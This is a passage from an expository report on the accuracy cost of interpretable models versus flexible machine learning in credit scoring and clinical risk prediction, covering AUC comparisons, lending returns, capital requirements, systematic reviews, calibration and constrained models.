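One result in the study counts against the idea that more work on the groupings would have closed the gap. If FICO's gap was small because developers had spent decades on credit bureau records, the gap should be wider on bank account data, which lenders began using much more recently. In models using only bank account data, XGBoost led logistic regression by 1.7 AUC points, about the same as its 1.8-point lead on bureau data. Zhao and Cochran had not divided borrowers into groups for the bank data, and they took the similar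 leads as a sign that doing so would not have helped much. But this compares two different kinds of data. A more direct test would have a professional team build scorecards from the same bureau records and record its hours.

The organisations behind the tests also had different interests. FICO was testing scorecards that it sells, while JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded FinRegLab's study. Staff at Upstart and Zest AI, which sell machine learning tools to lenders, gave feedback on that study. Large banks and technology companies are the main users of such models, so they benefit if regulators come to see the models as worthwhile. These interests don't show that either result is wrong. But outsiders can check only Zhao and Cochran's result, because they published their scores, sample sizes and methods, while FICO's announcement gave a range of percentages without the underlying KS values.

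### The gap as a return on lending

Researchers estimated how much money is at stake for a lender, which a gap in AUC does not measure, using records from a large trade credit insurer. The records covered European companies with more than €1 million in assets. The researchers trained about a dozen models on 76,089 credit exposures from 2019 and tested them on 44,000 to 61,000 exposures a year from 2020 to 2022. Models also had to meet European Central Bank standards for internal models, including at least seven distinct risk grades, and a random forest was excluded because it produced only four.

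The researchers then simulated a lender that invests €100 in every company with an acceptable grade. Each company pays interest that covers the lender's funding costs, the default risk predicted by the model and a margin of 0.5%. If the company defaults, the lender loses 45% of what it is owed.

A company with a predicted risk of 1% pays 5.5% interest. The lender earns €1.50 after funding costs if the company repays and loses about €47.50 if it defaults, so 32 repaid loans make up for one default.

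Lending with the best flexible model, a neural network, earned 0.14 to 0.21 percentage points a year more than lending with the best transparent model, an additive model. On €1 billion of loans, that is €1.4 million to €2.1 million a year. If all the gain came from avoiding defaults, a difference of 0.2 points would mean about four fewer defaults per 1,000 loans. The gap was wider when the lender accepted riskier companies, and it reached 0.25 to 0.30 points when the transparent model was a plain logistic regression.

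However, the neural network was among the worst models on AUC. XGBoost had the highest AUC in all three years but did not earn more than the best additive models. If neural networks are excluded, the cost of transparency in this test falls to zero.

The neural network's higher return may also be partly due to pricing. Each model set its own interest rates, up to a cap, and the simulated companies accepted any rate. In a real market, a company offered too high a rate because a model overestimated its risk could borrow elsewhere, but the simulation counts the extra interest as profit.

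The test years came after the training year, so the results also bear on Hand's argument that a flexible model's lead fades as conditions change. Every model's AUC fell by around 5% over two years, but XGBoost ranked first throughout. These years fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when conditions changed more than usual.

When performance is measured by returns, a loss of performance can be compared with the cost of labour. FICO's scorecards took 760 hours more than its flexible model, which would cost $76,000 at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour. If the extra work raised a lender's annual return by 0.2 percentage points, it would pay for itself within a year for any lender with more than $38 million in loans. A much smaller lender might do better to accept a weaker scorecard or use a flexible model. The same transparency requirement can therefore lead a large lender to spend more on labour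 and a small one to accept lower accuracy.

### The gap in capital requirements

A better model can also reduce the capital a bank must hold against losses, if the bank uses its own models to calculate that amount. Alonso and Carbó (2021), in *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, estimated this saving using nearly 75,000 loans from a major Spanish bank. Depending on the type of loan, the capital requirement was 12.4% to 17% lower with XGBoost than with Lasso, a form of logistic regression that drops weak inputs.

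To get these figures, they went through the steps a bank would follow:

1. Train both models on about 60,000 loans and predict the default risk of the other 15,000.
2. Sort those loans by predicted risk and divide them into 50 buckets of about 300.
3. Merge buckets until each differs clearly in risk from the others and the loans inside it are similar, as supervisors require. This left eight buckets for XGBoost and six for Lasso.
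4. Apply the Basel capital formula to each bucket.

Using more buckets saves capital because, under the formula, required capital rises less steeply as risk increases. In the earlier example, a bank would lose 20% of the balance on each home loan that defaults. If it puts all its loans in one bucket with a 1.5% default risk, it needs capital of 2.61% of the amount lent. If a better model splits the same loans into two equal buckets with risks of 0.5% and 2.5%, the requirements are 1.25% and 3.58%, an average of 2.41%. The bank needs about 8% less capital, although the borrowers are no safer. Lasso had assigned a risk of about 1.5% to many loans that XGBoost could separate by risk.

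The saving is small compared with the amount lent. On €1 billion of these home loans, the first requirement comes to €26.1 million, and cutting it by 12.4% to 17% frees €3.2 million to €4.4 million. The bank can replace that much shareholders' money with cheaper borrowing. If shareholders' money costs 8 percentage points a year more than borrowing (again an illustrative figure), the bank saves about €260,000 to €360,000 a year, or roughly 0.03% of the amount lent. That is much less than the 0.14 to 0.21 points in the trade credit test.

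Alonso and Carbó also varied the number of loans and inputs to separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of more data. Flexible models kept an advantage over logistic regression, but deep neural networks, the most complex, did not necessarily predict better than simpler flexible models.

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites the 12.4% to 17% saving as a potential benefit of machine learning, but does not mention that the comparison was with Lasso at one bank. In *Return on Investment on AI* (2021), Henri Fraisse and Matthias Laporte modelled corporate default for the largest banks operating in France and found that results varied by method. Their baseline imitated the banks' approved models, which combine logistic regression with expert judgement. Gradient boosting led to a higher capital charge than regulators would expect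 from a bank with no model, and random forests failed the compliance tests. Neural networks passed about as well as the traditional models and reduced the capital charge in some cases.

Laporte, Fraisse and Buisson (2022), in *AI and banks' own funds*, add that several of the models had similar AUCs. The neural networks saved capital because they could distinguish between low-risk companies, where the Basel formula rewards finer distinctions most. The Spanish and French results therefore differ on boosted trees but are consistent on how a saving can arise. They also point to a delay with flexible models, because some need frequent updates and a bank must get its supervisor's permission before it changes a model that determines its capital.

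## Comparisons in clinical risk prediction

Medical researchers have published so many comparisons of logistic regression with flexible models that reviewers can pool dozens of them. The average performance gap was zero when both models used the same short list of facts about each patient and the researchers tested them properly. Larger gaps mostly come from flawed tests, or from comparing a flexible model that has many inputs with an older risk score that has few. There is less evidence on models that use whole medical records, and flexible models clearly perform better on images.

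### A gap of zero in the sounder studies

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with at least one flexible model. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight events per predictor, where an event is a patient with the rarer outcome, such as death.

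They measured the gap on a logit scale:

logit(AUC) = ln (AUC ÷ (1 − AUC))

An AUC cannot go above 1, so gains get harder near the top, and the logit scale gives those gains more weight. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 counts as 0.35 on this scale, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.75.

A comparison had a low risk of bias if it passed five checks. The first was that the researchers validated both models soundly and reported clearly how. The other four were that they treated both models alike in the predictors they considered, any selection of variables beforehand, the handling of continuous variables such as age, and any correction for a rare outcome. The last column below converts the results for a case where logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80.

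| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Flexible model's lead in logit AUC (95% interval) | Flexible model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |
| High | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.85) |

The most common flaw was in the validation, which was unclear or possibly biased in 48 of the 71 studies. Often the researchers had selected variables or tuned a model on all their data, including the patients they later tested it on. This helps a flexible model more than a plain logistic regression, which has no settings to tune. Suppose a study tests its models on 312 patients, a quarter of the median sample, and 18% of them have the event. An AUC of 0.75 then has a standard error of about 0.04. If the team tries 20 versions of a boosted model and reports the best one, luck alone can raise the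 AUC by a few hundredths. Seven other studies did no validation at all, which inflates the measured performance of any model that can memorise its training patients.

The five checks for bias are rough. Christodoulou and colleagues counted unclear reporting as high risk, so some of the 137 high-risk comparisons may have been sound but badly described, and part of the advantage they found for machine learning may be real. The estimate of zero difference in the low-risk comparisons is also imprecise. The 1.8-point gap that Zhao and Cochran measured on US credit files equals 0.16 on the logit scale, which is inside the confidence interval for that estimate. A gap as large as the one in lending could therefore exist in medicine without being detected in these comparisons.

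Some researchers object that flexible models have an advantage only when there are many predictors. Christodoulou and colleagues replied that seven of the studies in their review had more than 100 predictors, and that the median difference in AUC across the 23 comparisons in those studies was −0.005, slightly in favour of logistic regression. All 23 comparisons had a high risk of bias, so they are weak evidence. But bias favoured flexible models elsewhere in the review, and these models still did not outperform logistic regression overall in the 23 comparisons.

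Small sample size is a stronger objection, and the reviewers accept that many studies had too few events per predictor. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression. Boosted trees also barely outperformed logistic regression on small samples of loans, so a pooled difference of zero across studies with a median of 1,250 patients is weak evidence about how well boosted trees could perform with a million patients.

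The algorithms were also dated. Single decision trees were the most common flexible method, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer. Single trees consistently did worse than the other flexible methods, which lowered the average for flexible methods as a group. Among the rest, the choice of algorithm made little difference. The logistic regressions were basic too. Only seven studies checked whether a predictor had a nonlinear effect, and 63 did not mention interactions. Improving both kinds of model might not have changed the difference in performance between them.

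Hu and colleagues criticise the review for pooling only AUCs and for not exploring why the gap varied between studies. The first limitation comes from the original studies, since 56 of the 71 did not address calibration. Christodoulou and colleagues agree that the reasons for the variation matter, but argue that researchers should investigate them by varying the conditions on the same data sets, because studies of different diseases differ in too many ways at once.

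### Later reviews of heart disease, stroke and surgery

More recent reviews cover newer algorithms, usually for one disease or procedure. *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* (2025) covers 59 studies of patients who had a percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a doctor opens a narrowed heart artery from the inside. It pools the studies' c-statistics, which are the same as AUCs for yes-or-no outcomes.

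| Outcome after PCI | Flexible model | Logistic regression or risk score | p-value | Studies at high risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.149 | 70% |
| Death over a longer period | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.178 | 93% |
| Bleeding | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.261 | 89% |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.373 | 69% |
| Major cardiac events | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.406 | 86% |

Flexible models led on all five outcomes by 4 to 10 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the test had little power. It compared two separately pooled averages without accounting for the fact that both models in a study had predicted outcomes for the same patients. The reviewers conclude from the lack of significance that the two kinds of model were comparable, which is too strong.

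There are better reasons to doubt the flexible models' lead. The reviewers took the best flexible model from each study, and the best of several models tends to score well partly by luck. In many studies the flexible model also had more inputs. For death over a longer period, the lead was 6 points when the inputs differed and 3 points when they were similar. But for death within a year it was 6 points with similar inputs, so unequal inputs do not explain the whole lead. Flawed validation might explain the rest. None of the bleeding studies tested its model on patients from elsewhere, and only one of the 15 studies of longer-term death had more than ten events per predictor. In one external test the reviewers describe, the machine learning score PRAISE had an AUC of 0.75, while the conventional score GRACE 2.0 had 0.81.

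Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, reviewed models that predict whether a patient has a badly narrowed heart artery, and did find a significant difference. In 12 studies with 89,143 patients, the models they classed as machine learning had an AUC 9 points higher than traditional approaches (95% interval 5 to 13).

But two of those 12 models were logistic regressions. The traditional side consisted mostly of established scores, including two versions of the Framingham score, which estimates the ten-year risk of developing heart disease rather than whether an artery is narrow today. The 9-point gap therefore measures the benefit of building a new model for the task, whether or not that model is interpretable. Guo and colleagues also pooled AUCs by algorithm across all 41 studies in their review. XGBoost averaged 0.82, random forests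 0.81 and logistic regression 0.78. This suggests a gap of about 4 points between boosted trees and logistic regression, less than half the 9-point gap, although the intervals overlap and the averages come from different sets of studies.

Two smaller reviews had opposite results. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which covers leaks after stomach cancer surgery, reported a pooled AUC of 0.846 for two flexible models and 0.775 for four regression models (p = 0.09). *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, which covers stroke patients who do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked vessel, reported an average AUC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for flexible models. The flexible models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, while the regression models ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. Small samples probably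 account for much of that spread.

A tie in a small study is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881 and XGBoost 0.885 on 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, twice the spread among their models. They warn against treating the result as evidence that the methods are equivalent.

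### Rebuilding the baseline

A stronger baseline should shrink the gap that a weak one can create. Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Baseline Models*, tested this on published studies. They define a strong baseline as a model that practitioners can read directly, tuned for the task and judged on suitable measures, including clinical usefulness. They picked five recent, well-cited papers with accessible data and built new baselines for four of them.

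| Prediction | Published type of model | Its AUC | AUC of readable baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive COVID-19 test | Boosted trees | 0.91 | Slightly lower |
| Death within 90 days of stomach cancer surgery | Mixed ensemble | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Heart disease, at hospitals outside the training data | Transformer network | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Death from COVID-19 | Autoencoder network | About 0.70 | About 0.83 |

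The first result is unsurprising because the model had seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow only 128 possible kinds of patient and leave few patterns for boosted trees to find. In the surgery study, the ensemble was 84% accurate and the regression 81%, but only 8.8% of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been more accurate than either, at 91%.

The heart disease study used a well-known dataset of 303 patients from Cleveland. Its transformer, a type of neural network used in language models, had a published accuracy of 96%. When Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt it, its accuracy was 90%, compared with 87% for logistic regression. If they tested on a tenth of the patients, as the original researchers did, that difference is one patient out of about 30. On patients from other hospitals, logistic regression was more accurate, at 74% compared with 70% for the transformer.

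These cases show that a published gap can vanish or reverse when someone improves the baseline. The team chose only a handful of papers, and not at random, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Whole medical records

The choice of baseline matters even more for whole medical records, because a short risk score leaves out almost everything in them. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, trained neural networks on records from 216,221 hospital stays at two US academic medical centres. They entered each record, without selecting variables, as a time-ordered series of small pieces of data, such as a drug name or a test result. At one hospital, the series also included the words of the doctors' notes. By discharge, the average record contained 216,744 pieces. The baselines were small logistic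 regressions based on published risk scores.

| Outcome | Neural networks (AUC at each hospital) | Small logistic regression (AUC at each hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, predicted after 24 hours | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.85 and 0.86 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days, predicted at discharge | 0.77 and 0.76 | 0.70 and 0.68 |
| Stay of at least seven days, predicted after 24 hours | 0.86 and 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.74 |

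A gap this large would affect staff workload on a ward. If alerts were set to catch 80% of deaths at the first hospital, staff would have to assess 7.4 patients for each death the networks correctly predicted, compared with 14.3 for the small regression. For every 100 deaths, 80 of them caught, that is about 590 assessments instead of 1,140.

But the two models differ in both method and inputs. The regression for deaths used 28 factors, mainly vital signs and common laboratory tests, while the networks used the whole record. A fair test of what deep learning adds would give the regression the whole record too. The team did build such models, which Tangchitnob (2023) describes in slides about the study in *Journal Club*. One logistic regression used every available variable but ignored timing. Another sorted the variables into five periods, from the past day to more than a year ago. But the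 article's main results and Google Research's announcement, *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, compare the networks only with the small regressions. The 7 to 11 points therefore don't measure the performance lost to transparency, because they come partly from the difference in data.

Some of those gains may also come from the judgement of the hospital's own staff. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) describes deep learning models trained on 42.9 million admissions, using only administrative data generated by clinicians' actions. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89 from basic patient details, admission information and first-day charges. If a doctor orders intensive treatment on the first day, the charges already show that the patient is very ill. A model that picks this up scores well but may give the doctor little new information.

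Rajkomar and colleagues also used more than 201,000 hours of processor time to tune the neural networks, although each prediction then took only milliseconds. The flexible model was the easier one to build in FICO's test, whereas here it saved the work of choosing variables by hand but needed far more computing.

John, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, made a larger and fairer comparison. They used logistic regression, XGBoost and two kinds of deep network to predict dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder, giving each method the same inputs from insurance claims and medical records. They trained models on six databases in the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea, then tested them on those and five others. The largest training set for dementia had 7.8 million people, of whom 306,923 developed the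 disease.

Logistic regression and XGBoost did not differ significantly in AUC. On new patients from the training database, none of the four methods was significantly better than the others. On other databases, the two deep networks did worse, mainly when trained on the smaller databases. As the number of dementia cases in the training data grew, all four methods converged on about the same AUC, but the deep networks needed many more cases to reach it.

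This is the best evidence that small samples alone do not explain the pooled difference of zero found in 2019, because here logistic regression performed about as well as boosted trees on millions of records. The data format probably helped logistic regression. Apart from age, sex and a score for other illnesses, every input recorded only whether the patient had a certain diagnosis or prescription in the past year. A yes-or-no input has no curve to learn, so the flexible models could gain from these inputs only through interactions. The format also left out test results and the order of events, which a transformer could have used.

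John and colleagues used a form of logistic regression that starts with thousands of possible codes and drops the weak ones. It may still keep more codes than a doctor could check at the bedside, so the tie does not mean that a one-page score would have done as well. They see promise in networks pretrained on large collections of medical records, such as BEHRT and CEHR-BERT, but did not test any. They also did not test a tabular foundation model, so their comparison cannot show whether one would have a lead like TabPFN-3's 5 points on loans.

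### Calibration and transfer to other hospitals

A hospital that adopts a model usually has different patients from those the model was built on. In the data used by John and colleagues, 4.8% of people in a US insurance database developed dementia within five years, compared with 1.1% at a South Korean hospital. A model built on the first group could easily overestimate everyone's risk in the second, and its AUC might not reveal the problem.

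Researchers can measure the damage with net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects needlessly:

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ number of patients

Here p is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If doctors treat anyone with a risk of at least 10%, they accept up to nine needless treatments for each necessary one, so the harm of a false positive is one ninth of the benefit of a true positive.

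In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, the true risk is 2% for 500 of them, 6% for 400 and 30% for 100. A flexible model from another hospital separates the three groups perfectly but doubles every risk. It puts the medium-risk group at 12%, so doctors treat all 500 medium-risk and high-risk patients. A simple model gives accurate probabilities but classifies 20 of the high-risk patients as medium-risk.

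| Model | AUC | Patients treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, risks doubled | 0.764 | 500 | 54 | 446 | 4.4 |
| Simple, well calibrated | 0.748 | 80 | 24 | 56 | 17.8 |
| Flexible, after correction | 0.764 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 22.2 |

The flexible model's AUC is 1.6 points higher than the simple model's, but it is only a quarter as useful until someone corrects its predicted probabilities. This correction matters four times as much as the choice of model. A hospital with enough local outcome data can make it, much as a lender adjusts its predicted default rate, and the flexible model is then more useful than the simple one.

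Less flexible models can be poorly calibrated too. John and colleagues found that calibration was worse on outside databases for all four methods, most of all for dementia, where differences in patients' ages mattered. One of the deep networks had the worst calibration overall, but among models with an AUC of at least 0.70, calibration did not differ significantly between the four methods.

Researchers can also spoil the calibration of a readable model. To improve their baselines, Wolfrath and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, a common remedy when few patients have the event. Christodoulou and colleagues warn against such corrections because they distort the predicted risks. In the COVID-19 data, 1.83% of patients died. If the weights give deaths and survivals equal total weight, a patient with a true risk of 2% gets a prediction of about 52%, which is too inaccurate to guide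 treatment.

Sometimes the ranking itself fails to carry over. In a 2019 contest to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, teams trained models on 40,336 patients from two hospitals. The winners' boosted trees had an AUC of 0.868 on those patients. At a third hospital, the top five teams all scored below zero on the organisers' measure of clinical usefulness. Wolfrath and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and expect simpler models to hold up better, but could not test this because the third hospital's data never became public. The results of John and colleagues suggest that flexibility alone did not cause the failures and that too few training cases may have contributed. XGBoost carried over to new databases as well as logistic regression did, while the deep networks had trouble when trained on too few cases.

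Rajkomar and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate network for each hospital. The method worked at both hospitals, but the study did not establish how well a network trained at one hospital would work at another. That question matters most for hospitals with too few past patients to train their own network.

### The gap by type of data

Images and waveforms, such as heart tracings, are different because logistic regression has no practical way to use them directly. It would have to give each pixel a fixed weight, even though a tumour can appear anywhere in a scan. Someone has to turn the image into measurements first, and the model can't use any information they leave out. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly better on images and text. Under the US rules described earlier, software that analyses images is a medical device however readable it is, so a hospital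 there would not avoid regulation by choosing a simpler model.

In the review by Guo and colleagues, machine learning's lead over traditional approaches was smaller with imaging data (4 points) than with ordinary clinical data (13 points). These figures do not measure what a readable model loses on raw images. XGBoost, the most common algorithm in those comparisons, works on measurements taken from a scan and not on the scan itself. The traditional approaches also varied, and one study used a panel of expert readers.

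| Type of data | Main evidence | Gap between logistic regression and flexible models |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of predictors | 145 low-risk comparisons pooled by Christodoulou and colleagues | Zero on average, but a gap of up to about 3 AUC points is possible |
| Full record, reduced to yes-or-no codes | Eleven databases tested by John and colleagues | No significant difference from XGBoost; deep networks did worse when trained on smaller databases |
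| Full record, with timing, test results and notes | Two hospitals studied by Rajkomar and colleagues | 7 to 11 points over small regressions, part of it due to richer inputs |
| Images and waveforms | Assessment by Hu and colleagues; mixed comparisons pooled by Guo and colleagues | Clear lead for flexible models on raw images; size against a readable model not established |

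## The accuracy cost of building transparency into flexible models

Most of the comparisons so far are between a plain logistic regression and boosted trees or a neural network, so the gap mixes the accuracy lost to readability with the accuracy lost to a crude method. Researchers can separate these losses by restricting a flexible method so that people can read it or rely on part of its behaviour, then comparing it with the unrestricted version on the same data. In these experiments, additive models lost almost no accuracy and were sometimes more accurate. Rules that fix the direction of an input's effect typically lowered AUC by less than 0.2% on large data sets, and by up to 2.9% on a smaller one. Scores simple enough to add up by hand lost one to three AUC points on average.

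### Asthma and the pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another their AUC was about 0.02 higher. The team still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

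Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept asthmatic patients alive.

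The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthma as an input, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the weight on asthma and change it.

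In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second data set, which held 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. This time they used additive models, which give each input its own readable curve. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a much larger data set with thousands of inputs. LogitBoost, in the table below, is a form of boosted trees.

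| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC for pneumonia, but only about 470 patients in the test set died, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01 and the differences could be due to chance. The readmission result is better evidence of how much accuracy is lost to transparency. Logistic regression was 3.1 points behind boosted trees, while the additive model was 0.4 points behind without pairs and matched boosted trees with pairs. A study that tested only logistic regression and boosted trees would have found a loss of about 3 points.

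The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, but displayed it as a graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. Its graphs also showed a lower predicted risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care.

Correcting these graphs would probably lower the measured AUC. The patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a model that treats asthma as dangerous predicts their deaths less accurately. That model would still be safer for deciding whom to admit.

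The AUCs from the 1990s and 2015 do not form a trend, because the large gap, 0.86 against 0.77, came from a data set that the 2015 study did not use. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the data that both periods share, but instead of AUC it reported the share of patients who died among those a model expected to survive. When each of its eight models selected the safest 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died, and the models' error rates were within 1% of each other.

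The logistic regressions probably differed too. The 1997 version had 20 inputs and nine interactions, and its developers had screened the inputs using all 14,199 patients, including the test patients, which may have inflated its results. The 2015 results include no neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, says the additive model does as well on these data as the best networks from the 1990s.

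Pneumonia studies also differ in the outcomes they predict. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* counts severe complications and admission to intensive care, as well as death, as dire outcomes. That definition might also have removed the asthma problem, because patients sent to intensive care would have counted as bad outcomes even if they recovered well.

### How an additive model learns its curves

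An additive model with pairs has this form:

log odds = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + … + f₁₂(age, heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve, or for a pair of inputs a grid of values. Schwartz and colleagues describe the fitting method used by the explainable boosting machine, a common version. It works like gradient boosting, except that each tree can use only one input:

1. Fit a small tree to the errors using only age.
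2. Do the same with heart rate, then with every other input in turn.
3. Go round all the inputs again, up to thousands of times. Because each tree changes the predictions only slightly, the order of the inputs hardly matters.
4. Add up all the trees that used age to get a single curve for age, and do the same for the other inputs.
5. Look for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors, and add the most useful ones.

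The pneumonia model had 46 single-input terms and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Its age term rose from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about +0.35 for those aged 85 or over. All else equal, that difference of 0.60 in log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8.

Pairs of inputs matter for the rural lender described earlier, whose wage earners default more on flexible loans and whose seasonal earners default more on fixed ones. The single-input curves would be flat, but a grid for income type and loan type would add 0.59 to the log odds in the two risky cells and subtract 0.59 in the two safe ones. The model would then match boosted trees without anyone having to specify the combination in advance.

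Schwartz and colleagues tested an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, on loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. They trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from the following three and a half years. The additive model had an AUC of 0.674, XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. The additive model's AUC was still 0.672 when it used 20 inputs instead of more than 80. XGBoost's lead over logistic regression was small and the models were not extensively tuned, so this is weak evidence that additive models can close a large gap. But it does show that an additive model can match XGBoost on loans made after the training period.

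One of the model's pair terms made little financial sense, because it implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. Adding nine pairs improved the model by at most 0.4% on any of the study's measures, so a lender could leave them all out with almost no loss in performance.

### Monotonic constraints on boosted trees

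A lender can also keep boosted trees and control only the direction of certain effects. It might require, for example, that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. A scorecard developer does this by merging bins. With boosted trees, the software enforces the rule as it grows each tree:

1. For each possible split on the number of late payments, it compares the predictions on the two sides.
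2. It rejects the split if borrowers with more late payments would get a lower predicted risk.
3. If it accepts the split, it limits the predictions on both sides so that later splits cannot reverse the order.
4. It adds up the trees. Each tree obeys the rule, so the total does too.

The rule must hold for every applicant when the other inputs stay the same, which can reduce accuracy if an effect differs between groups. Suppose the rural lender requires that flexible repayment dates never lower the predicted risk. The model can still learn that wage earners default more often on flexible loans. But seasonal earners default less often on them, so the software rejects a split on repayment dates for this group and gives all seasonal earners the same 8% risk. The AUC falls from 0.64 to 0.60.

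The loss of accuracy was usually small on real data. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost with and without monotonicity constraints on five public data sets. The constrained and unconstrained models used the same cases, inputs and range of settings, so the difference in their performance measures the effect of the constraints.

The table gives each loss as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC, with the range across the three libraries. A negative loss means the constrained model did better. The last column shows the loss when Koklev reversed every constraint in XGBoost, for example by forcing predicted risk to rise with income.

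| Data set | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Loss with correct direction | Loss with wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | about 4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | 9.7% |

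If an unconstrained model has an AUC of 0.90, a 2.9% loss is 2.6 points.

Koklev found that constraints reduced accuracy least on the two largest data sets, although, as explained earlier, a constraint could reduce it more as data grow. This is probably because the true effects mostly ran in the expected direction. With enough data, an unconstrained model learns this, so the constraint changes little. Give Me Some Credit is the better evidence of the two because Koklev constrained most of its inputs.

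Five data sets are too few to separate the effects of sample size and the number of constraints. The Polish data combined a moderate sample with 41 constraints, and Koklev suspects that this combination caused the loss. There was no clear loss on the German data, which had a smaller sample, but with only 300 test cases even a 2% loss could have gone undetected.

AUC also understated the loss of accuracy on the Polish data. The Brier score, which reflects calibration as well as ranking, got about 13% worse. Precision in finding the 4.7% of companies that went bankrupt, averaged over all cut-offs, fell by 14% to 16%. A bank that uses such a model to set prices or calculate capital could lose more than the AUC suggests.

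Constraints in the wrong direction reduce AUC by 8.6% on average, compared with 0.9% for correct ones in XGBoost. The 21.2% loss on the Give Me Some Credit dataset would lower an AUC of 0.86 to 0.68. Koklev advises lenders to leave an input unconstrained if its effect may change direction, as the effect of age often does.

However, a constraint can lower AUC and still be right. Doctors would want a pneumonia model in which asthma never lowers the predicted risk, but in the historical data asthma is associated with lower risk.

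Constraints can also affect some borrowers more than others. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues used Lending Club loans to compare XGBoost with and without constraints. The constraints pulled individual risk estimates towards the average. They lowered the estimates more for borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid, which is why the constrained model performed worse.

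### Scores with whole-number points

Some users need a model they can work out without a computer. A developer can round the weights of a logistic regression to whole numbers, but this may lose accuracy. RiskSLIM, a method by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, looks for the best whole numbers directly. It minimises:

error of the predicted probabilities + penalty × number of inputs used

With ten inputs and integer weights from −5 to 5, there are about 26 billion possible scores. The software avoids checking each one by ruling out whole groups that cannot beat the best score found so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no better score exists within those limits.

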